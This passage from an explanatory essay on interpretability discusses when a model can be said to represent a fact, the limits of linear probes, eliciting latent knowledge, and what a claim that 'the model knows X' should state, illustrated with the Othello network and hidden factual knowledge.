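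Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for a system to represent a fact: a part of the system carries information about the fact, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can get the fact wrong. On a natural reading, the circuit does not meet the second condition for that fact. A probe would miss this because it tests only whether the information is present.

The problem becomes harder when people can't check the facts themselves. Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for getting a system to report, in terms people understand, what it has worked out in such cases. A probe doesn't automatically help, because the ambiguity in Friedl and colleagues' example of computer code applies to probes too. If a model's activations represent both whether the code is correct and whether the engineer would call it correct, a probe trained on the engineer's verdicts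 may learn to read either one.

With access to the internals, researchers can look for several directions that fit the labels equally well and examine the cases where those directions give different answers. They can also change each direction and see how this affects the model's other behaviour, such as whether it avoids running the faulty code. This may show that the model distinguishes two things that people had been treating as one. But researchers won't be able to tell which of the two should be called "correct" unless they can check at least a few cases by other means.

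### What a claim of knowledge should state

Besides the two levels and the budget, a claim that "the model knows X" should state the method of reading and the control that the result had to beat. For the two main examples, that might look like this:

| | Othello network | Hidden factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| System level | All 512 activations at one layer | Activations at one layer for a question and a proposed answer |
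| Domain level | Whether each square is mine, theirs or empty | Which of two answers is correct |
| Method of reading | Linear probe, then intervention | Linear probe |
| Budget | 3.5 million games available for training, though about 100,000 samples were enough | About 2,000 training questions, and 1,000 sampled answers per test question |
| Control | Untrained network; predictions without the intervention | The model's own probabilities; in later work, other models' activations |

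Leaving out any of these can change the conclusion. The Othello network seems to know little more than which squares are empty when the domain is "black" and "white" and a linear probe reads its states. An untrained language model seems to know who received the mango when the mapping is non-linear and there is no control. Gemma knows who makes the Volvo B58 if the test is whether a linear probe can rank six answers, but not if the model has to answer the question when asked.
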